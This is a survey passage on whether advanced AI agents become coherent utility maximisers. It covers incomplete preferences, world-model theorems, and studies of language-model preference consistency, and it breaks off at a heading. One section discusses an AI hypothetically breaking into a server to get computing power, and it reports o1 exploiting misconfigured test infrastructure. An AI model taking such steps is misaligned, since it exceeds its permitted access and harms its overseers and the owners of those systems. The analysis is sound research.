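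Gambles cause trouble for such agents. Suppose onion pizza is worth 1.5 to David and 1.25 to John. A coin toss between anchovy and mushroom is worth 2 to David and 1.5 to John, so both prefer it to onion, although as a pair they prefer neither anchovy nor mushroom to onion. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds this implausible and proves that ruling it out means giving up the independence axiom if the agent has enough unranked options. In another case, a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. The first box offers the same chances of the same prizes as the second, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. But however the coin landed, the agent would have no preference between the actual contents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for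 Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should prefer the first box anyway.

### Avoiding losses without ranking everything

Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and so keep the album. This policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, without ever making it act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

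Thornley therefore argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

Gustafsson objects that once the agent has the album, it has no reason to refuse the plain egg, because what it could have had earlier is no longer available. This objection concerns what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what capable machines will do, and a machine with a memory can follow the policy even if Gustafsson is right.

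*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) extends the defence to uncertain events. Petersen's agent looks at the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent applying this rule while reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Petersen argues that an agent's earlier choices need not gradually fill every gap in its preferences and make it behave as if they were complete. Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. If the agent doesn't know which choices are coming, some gaps may close over time. But Petersen proves that gaps close only when new options appear, and that the number of options the agent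 can't rank against each other limits how many gaps can close.

### What the gaps can cost

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that avoiding losses isn't enough, because an agent with unranked options may miss gains. Suppose David and John get one offer each evening to trade their pizza for another, and either can veto the trade. On 10 evenings out of 100, they could trade mushroom for anchovy, but John vetoes it. On another 20, they could trade anchovy for pepperoni, but David vetoes it.

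They could agree that John will always give up his veto and David will give up his half the time. On average, they would then get anchovy instead of mushroom 10 times and pepperoni instead of anchovy 10 times. Overall, 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and John and David each gain 10 units of utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have a reason to commit to more complete preferences, until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

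The agent misses the gain because it vetoes one offer at a time. An agent that follows Petersen's rule and foresees the offers would compare whole plans, and reject "veto both" because the agreement is better by both utility functions. So the example doesn't refute Petersen, but it does show how closely a far-sighted agent with gaps can resemble one without them. If an agent can randomise, every plan that it can't improve by all its utility functions at once is also a best plan by some weighted sum of them. For example, the pizza agreement is among the best plans for someone who counts David's utility twice as much as John's.

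We may then be unable to tell the two kinds of agent apart within a single foreseen series of choices. They can still differ when something unforeseen happens, because nothing commits an agent with gaps to the same weights next time. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their traders are oddly inconsistent, since they look far ahead when they sign the agreement but not at all when they trade. The agreement may also fail if the traders expect different offers or can't agree on how to divide the gains.

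### A pressure of unknown strength

Even if an agent can remain partly coherent, something may push it towards full coherence. Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that an agent also has internal preferences, which may conflict even when its behaviour looks reasonable. For example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The couples behave alike now, but probably won't for long.

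Suppose a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that offers less than the $5 one did. If the assistant wants its owner to have money, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices. Its makers have a similar reason, and a competitor that doesn't waste money has an advantage. Grace expects the changed agent to resemble the old one with fewer conflicts. For example, an agent that sometimes trades 10 blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15 might settle on 12. It would also be more effective, and so more goal-directed, because it would no longer work against itself.

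These incentives need not lead to any change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for change: the agent must be able to detect the conflict, expect to lose enough from it to make it a priority, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences. The pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases. Grace notes that people still violate expected utility in Allais's lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years.

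Coherence also takes time and effort. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never makes an incoherent move with one that makes them 1% of the time but is 1% faster. The faster agent is more likely than not to finish a task of up to 68 steps without a mistake (0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505), so it usually wins on short tasks and loses on long ones. The post argues that the pressure to be coherent is stronger among rivals who look for inconsistencies to exploit than in the solitary environments where developers train most AI models.

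This suggests that coherence spreads unevenly. An agent that never trades between two settings loses nothing by being inconsistent across them, so the incentives Grace describes give it no reason to change.

### Values that depend on the context

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubts that the pressure leads to full coherence. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) defines strong coherence as choosing actions to maximise a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod finds no such function in people or other animals, and prefers *shard theory*, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. On this theory, values are influences on decisions. Reward strengthens these influences, and they are most active in situations like those in which the reward occurred. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, for example, but mammals value play and friendship for their own sake.

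That example shows that animals don't share the goal for which evolution selected them, but an animal that always traded play against friendship at the same rate would still be coherent. So the case against strong coherence needs evidence that these rates change with the situation. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with more training.

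One commenter suggests a middle position, in which agents resolve the conflicts they notice among their values but don't want to become utility maximisers overall, because they would have to give up some of those values. Another replies that such agents might still build a machine that maximises a fixed goal. Coherence could then spread to the world's most powerful agents even if no existing agent changed its own values.

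### A researcher who runs out of computing power

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished written dialogue from late 2024, discusses this question through an example. Suppose an AI system can complete a six-month research project in machine learning, and partway through it needs more computing power. The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen thinks the system would probably at least try to work out a plan to get it by breaking into a server. Matt MacDermott thinks the system might never consider breaking in.

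MacDermott starts from the idea that a system can plan in one area and follow habits in another. For example, it might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It could also know how to break into a server but never use that knowledge to plan, much as the theory of fragmented beliefs says people fail to retrieve things they know.

Gillen replies that research constantly requires noticing that something is missing, finding a way to get it and using it to continue. A system that has learned to do this in thousands of situations should do the same when it runs short of computing power. Gillen claims that any truly original project has more than ten parts that are less like the system's training than the break-in would be. If the system can handle those, it would be strange for its planning to stop at the break-in.

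The weak point is the word "like", which neither MacDermott nor Gillen can define. MacDermott argues that similarity depends on how the system learns and stores information. Some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son, so they could use the same fact more easily in one plan than in another. Gillen answers that general ways of searching memory, such as thinking of a hundred related things, work for any kind of fact. His answer makes it plausible that the system could find the plan, but MacDermott asked whether it would tend to look for one.

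MacDermott also denies that greater competence requires more planning. For example, a chess program will play better if it learns to judge positions better, even if its search stays the same. Developers might likewise train a research system to prefer a certain style of research. MacDermott expects this to change which ideas occur to the system, without giving it a new goal by which to judge them. Gillen thinks such a habit would be fragile, because after six months of work the system might notice that it never has certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this. Gillen is assuming that the system examines its own methods and is free to change them. The dialogue ends before the two discuss such reflection in detail.

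Gillen's argument is stronger for means than for goals. If it is right, a system working on a project will consider anything that might help with that project. But the argument doesn't show that the system still wants the project to succeed while it is doing something else. A system could search very broadly for means within each task and have a different goal in the next one, which would leave it only partly coherent.

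The dialogue's remarks about language models are out of date. Gillen wrote that they mostly lacked "robust planning", the ability to keep going when new obstacles appear. Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model got past a broken security challenge by exploiting misconfigured test infrastructure. This fits Gillen's prediction that planning will come to include means nobody intended. But we can't tell from this whether the model was searching for anything that would help or repeating habits that training had rewarded, and it isn't evidence that an agent keeps the same goal from one task to the next.

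## What success on limited goals implies about an agent's world model, from 2024

An agent's behaviour can show what information the agent must have, even though it often doesn't show how the agent reached its choices. Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems that reverse the usual method of decision theory. The theorems assume only that an agent, whatever its preferences or design, succeeds nearly as often as the best policy on some set of goals. From this they derive what the agent's behaviour must encode about the world.

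*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) begins with an agent that makes a single decision, such as a prediction, and keeps doing well when someone interferes with its surroundings. Suppose the agent must guess whether a pump works. If someone breaks the pump with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it alone, it works with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, where *p* is the chance that it worked before. The best guess changes from "works" to "broken" when this probability falls to ½. If an agent that always makes the best guess switches at *q* = 0.375, then *p* must be 0.8. The agent must also know what causes what. For example, it should stop relying on a pressure gauge once someone has jammed the needle, because jamming the needle doesn't affect the pump.

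Richens and Everitt prove that, except in some finely tuned cases, the best decisions under all such interventions determine the causal relations and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility. If the decisions are slightly worse, the relations and probabilities inferred from them contain errors that grow in proportion to the regret. But the theorem excludes decisions that affect utility by changing the environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts over several steps.

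### Goals made of sub-goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem for such agents. The environment is an MDP without rewards, with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

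The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth *n* or less,

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves the goal}).$$

If the best policy gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a δ of 0.1 requires the robot to succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Reading a probability from either-or choices

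Suppose we want to find the probability P that a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that involves pushing the door ten times and that it can achieve in two ways. It can ring a bell before pushing, and succeed if the door opens more than *k* times, or flash a light before pushing, and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times. The robot's first action shows which it has chosen, so we can ask for just that action at different values of *k*, without the robot having to push the door.

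The robot can always get back to the door, so its best chance of success depends only on P. If P is 0.7, the chances are:

| *k* | More than *k* openings (bell) | At most *k* openings (light) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The best policy switches from the bell to the light at *k* = 7, which suggests that P is about 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. This is true at *k* = 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the robot first chooses the light at 6, 7 or 8.

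In general, let X be the number of openings in N attempts, and *k*\* the first value at which the robot chooses the light. The robot may choose the light there only if Pr(X ≤ *k*\*) is at least (1 − δ) times Pr(X > *k*\*). Since these two probabilities add up to 1, Pr(X ≤ *k*\*) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The robot's choice of the bell one step earlier gives the same minimum for Pr(X ≥ *k*\*). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, *k*\* must then be within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average, NP.

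Each attempt takes two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the right result, and the first action is one more, so *n* = 2N + 1. Dividing by N, we get the error bound for the estimate P̂ = *k*\*/N:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/9), or 0.24, at depth 11 and √(0.5/90), or 0.07, at depth 101.

| Depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
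|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Long goals can therefore make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 1,001 must encode about as accurate a model as one that succeeds 90% as often on goals of depth 101.

If δ is small and NP(1 − P) is large, X is close to normally distributed, and the error is of order δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 1,001, this sharper version gives an error of about 0.007, compared with 0.024 from the general bound. It doesn't apply to probabilities near 0 or 1 unless *n* is very large.

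### What an agent may leave out

Suppose the door opens once in 1,000 pushes. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The door will most likely stay shut through all 50 pushes, so even the best policy bets on no openings. It would make the same choices if the door were locked or if P were 1.3%. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents may not learn such rare transitions.

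Other goals may still reveal them. If the robot also has a fair coin, we can ask it to choose between the door opening on the next push and the coin landing heads ten times in a row. The best choice depends on whether P is above 1/1,024. So what an agent must know about rare events depends on what else is in its world and which goals it must achieve.

A short-sighted agent, which has goals only for the next state, may encode nothing about how likely any transition is. If two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, always pressing the left one is optimal whether the probability is 1% or 99%. An optimal choice shows only that no other action is better, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive any limit on a transition probability from such choices.

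An agent with a single reward function also encodes much less than a full model. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume that every environment with S states and A actions is equally likely. There are Aˢ policies that choose an action based only on the current state. Swapping the effects of two actions changes which one is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives exactly S log₂ A bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. This fits the success of Delayed Q-learning, which learns to maximise one reward without estimating a full model.

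### Agents that break the assumptions

Real agents may do well on many long goals but fail completely on others. Their δ is then 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For this they used a simpler method than in the proof. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the estimates was often small:

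| Goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The error hardly falls beyond depth 50, probably because the agents' own knowledge is limited. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. If a transition has a probability of 0.2, an estimate from 100 tries will typically be off by about 0.03 through chance alone.

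The experiment shows that one can infer a model from an imperfect agent's choices. But these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model acquires one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of that second kind. For each goal, such an agent stores only the long-run value of each action, which is a probability-weighted average over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads either to state A, worth 10 for some goal, or to state B, worth 0. If the agent gives the action a value of 7, the probability of A must be 0.7. If A and B were worth the same for that goal, the action's value would not determine the probability, but its value for a second goal might.

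With enough goals, one can solve these equations for all the probabilities. For finite environments with random transitions, the guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, but fewer were enough in practice. In a grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models from 1 goal when each move always had the same result, 4 goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The method requires access to the agent's stored values, whereas the method of Richens and colleagues requires only its choices.

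### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, but only if δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to choose between the bell and the light, and it will always succeed at least half as often as the best policy. The bound is also weaker, at 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 at depth 101.

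For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes uses much simpler goals. The goal "at most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of results. One can instead ask the agent to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. If the best policy prefers one opening to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one opening, P must be between 0.28 and 0.32. The error with such goals is of order (log *n*)/*n*, again if δ is below ½.

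Cifuentes also proves that the result for random policies holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. This works because the goals have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as it needs to, so it does as well as one that knows the way. Only the first choice, between the bell and the light, takes skill, because the agent must judge which event is likelier. The proof's key goals therefore test judgments of probability more than movement. An agent that navigates expertly but judges odds badly would fail them, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Cifuentes notes that the result for hidden states might not hold if slow agents were penalized.

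These goals also refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent sees, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without any world model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore asks what an agent must predict about its own observations. The agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a given series of actions. If its average regret is low, it must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the event's chance is far from 50%. But these bets don't reveal the chance, because the same bet is best whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To estimate it, one can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary the lottery's chance. With ten such lotteries and no mistakes by the agent, the typical error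 in the estimated chance is at most 5 percentage points.

Such an agent also needs a memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent that can't remember which corridor it entered must make the same bet in both about whether the door will open. On average, its success rate is at least 44% below the best achievable rate.

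For fully observed environments, Nayebi limits average regret instead of setting a limit for every goal, and allows agents to randomise. The guarantee then covers only the average error over all transitions, and part of the error bound doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. With an average regret of 0.1, an agent could be completely wrong about one transition in ten and right about the others. If each of two buttons lights a lamp half the time, even an exact model doesn't determine whether the right-hand button would have worked on an occasion when the left-hand one did.

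### Competence in pieces

Letting *n* grow without limit would give a perfect model for any fixed δ below 1, but imperfect agents may not keep δ fixed. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent that considers only its goal and the current state exceeds any such δ on some deep enough goal. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to get one step right succeeds less than half as often as that policy on a goal that repeats the step 69 times.

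Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, their bound on the error is 0.04. But the procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so someone must already know that probability.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent to do badly on a fraction of goals, and covers only actions that have their intended effect, such as picking up a block within reach. If the agent comes within 0.1 of the best chance of success on all but 5% of goals, then at depth 100 the probability that an estimate is off by more than about 0.11 is below 3%. This bound assumes that the agent's failures on different goals are independent, which seems doubtful, because an agent that is wrong about a door will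 probably fail many of the goals that involve it.

### Whether the agent uses the model, and for what

"Encoded in the policy" means that someone can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. But whoever filled in the table would have needed information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at so many goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

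This also distinguishes their theorem from Savage's, which can assign an agent false beliefs. In their theorem, the agent's success ties the recovered probabilities to the real ones.

Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions, and it seems to have encoded more about the arm than it used. The world model they extracted from the agent also predicted the arm's velocity accurately. A new policy trained entirely inside that model was nearly optimal at reaching target velocities, although they had not trained the original agent to do that.

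A world model doesn't imply a single goal, because the same probabilities are useful for any goal. In the theorem, we give the agent its goal, and the same robot must be able to open the door or leave it shut, as we ask. In a simulation of a car on a hill, Letcher and colleagues also extracted nearly identical models from agents trained to reach target positions and agents trained to reach target velocities.

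An agent that succeeds at enough goals must have roughly accurate information about what its actions do, whichever goal it is pursuing. But it can still value an hour of free time differently at home and at work, so the theorem does little to settle the dispute over whether coherence spreads.

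## How coherent language models' choices are, from 2023

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can answer thousands of questions about what it would choose without tiring, so researchers can test its coherence far more thoroughly than a person's. Many of their tools come from economists who studied shoppers.

### Measuring consistency from choices

Revealed-preference theory infers what people want from what they choose. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on coffee and tea in each of two weeks:

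| | Price of a coffee | Price of a tea | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had $2 left, so they seem to prefer the week 1 basket. By the same reasoning, in week 2 they seem to prefer the week 2 basket. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a utility function fits a set of such choices if and only if they contain no cycle like this, of any length. The triviality objection does not apply to this test because utility is allowed to depend only on what is in the basket.

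Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. A basket counts as rejected only if it cost at most a share *e* of what the shopper spent, and the index is the largest *e* for which the choices are consistent. Here each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the index can be 1 even for inconsistent choices if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. This almost never happens with randomly drawn prices.

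The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that one utility function can explain. It also works for options without prices. Suppose a model chooses once from each of the ten pairs of holiday destinations A, B, C, D and E. It picks the destination that comes first in the alphabet, except that it picks E over A. This creates seven cycles, such as A over B, B over E and E over A. All of them include the choice of E over A, so dropping it removes every cycle. Utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A to E explain the other nine choices, so the index is 0.9.

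Finding the fewest choices to drop to make the rest consistent is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026). Researchers who study language models often count cycles among three options instead. In the example, three of the ten triples form a cycle. If the inconsistent choice had been C over A, only one triple would form a cycle, but the Houtman–Maks index would still be 0.9. Random answers produce cycles in a quarter of all triples on average.

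### Models as shoppers

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. With 100 runs in each area, its choices were fully consistent in 95 runs on risk, 89 on time, 81 on social preferences and 92 on food. The model was more consistent than human subjects. The test was hard to pass by chance, because 99.9% of simulated random choosers were inconsistent.

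*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average Afriat indices for four later models. On choices about risk, GPT and DeepSeek scored 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953. Averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980.

These scores are weaker evidence of coherence than they seem. A model that always spends half its budget on each good gets a perfect score, because its choices maximize a utility equal to the product of the two quantities. Each test also covers only one area, so a model could value money differently in each area and still score 1 in all of them.

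### Opposite claims about larger models

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, like a "hot mess". In his survey, one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group judged more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. But the survey measured people's impressions, and an entity that does more things has more chances to look inconsistent.

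Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found the reverse in 23 language models, including GPT-4o. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then fitted each event with a utility that varies randomly around an average. If two events have average utilities of 1 and 0, with variances of ½ each, the first should be chosen in 84% of comparisons. These utilities predicted choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the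 highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But combining a model's answers from both orders of the options can hide inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent between them.

### One noisy ordering or several

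Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80%, a single ordering with independent noise implies that A beats C at least 80%.

They asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For every model and task, the answers violated the condition more than noise would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

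A mixture of orderings could produce such violations. Suppose a model follows one of three orderings at random: ABC, BCA or CAB. Each is consistent, but overall the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, each two thirds of the time. Mixtures often predicted new comparisons better than a single ordering did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The number of orderings varied greatly. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five and Gemma 4 31B only one. Gemma 4 31B still violated the condition there, so mixtures can't be the whole explanation. Several orderings also don't always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in one ordering and 41st in another, which looks more like confusion about Denver's population than a difference in values.

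### Random errors and the "hot mess"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested a version of the 2023 conjecture that concerns mistakes. They split a model's error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance, and define

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose two models write programs that must pass ten tests, and both fail two tests on average. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1:

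| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fails each test 20% of the time | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

On this measure, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt will pass a test that the last attempt failed.

Hägele and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

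Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty may not fully explain this, because error-incoherence was also higher in the longer half of attempts at the same question, even though these were about as accurate as the shorter half. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning may therefore be a symptom of an attempt going wrong rather than the cause.

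As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Larger models still made fewer mistakes. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and variance from 0.2 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

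Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because making random errors is different from lacking a goal. An archer with an unsteady hand misses in all directions but is still trying to hit the target, while a broken clock makes the same kind of mistake every time and has no goal. A model's choices can also be free of randomness and still fit no utility function, for example if it reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

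Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that if training did reward the wrong thing, bias (consistent error) would dominate. Averaging many answers reduces random error, as they showed with o4-mini, but an agent that acts in the world usually can't undo an action and try again.

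Reasoning seems to make models' preferences more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering than when they did not. Hägele and colleagues' main result instead compares long and short reasoning.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

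If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, the model should put more effort into outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, for outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a given country or adopting a given policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used for fitting.

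The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents, after being told in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. For each model, Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for outcomes in the top third of its own ranking with texts written for outcomes in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes.

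| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| High-utility instead of low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the simplest explanation for this, that the models were already writing as well as they could. The last shows that promised outcomes can affect the quality of the writing, at least when the outcomes are harmful enough.

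The result shows that a utility function can predict nearly all of a model's choices between two options without predicting how hard it will work. It doesn't prove that the models have no preferences about these outcomes, because a model might write equally well for either outcome if it doubts the offer or treats doing a good job as a duty whatever the reward. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

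Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in specific situations. The probability of following a principle differed between the general and specific cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these differences may not be inconsistencies. For example, a model may approve of sacrificing one person to save five but refuse to let a car hit two people to save five. A single utility function could produce both answers if it gave extra weight to harm the car causes by swerving.

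### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B) for amounts of money instead of choices. They described a traveller's or tenant's preferences to the models. They then asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

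Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $650 for one that costs $400. The first flight is worth $200 more than its price and the second $250 more, so the second could cost another $50 before the two were equally good. If the model answers $90 when asked directly how much more the second could cost, its answers are inconsistent by $40.

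After 15 answers to each question, no model's average answers all fitted a single set of dollar values. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Ford and colleagues caution that the hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors may not mean the models are worse at judging hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave clearly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, but they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

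People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. One can't tell whether the models are less consistent than people without asking people the same questions. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

### Stable rankings of unstable strength

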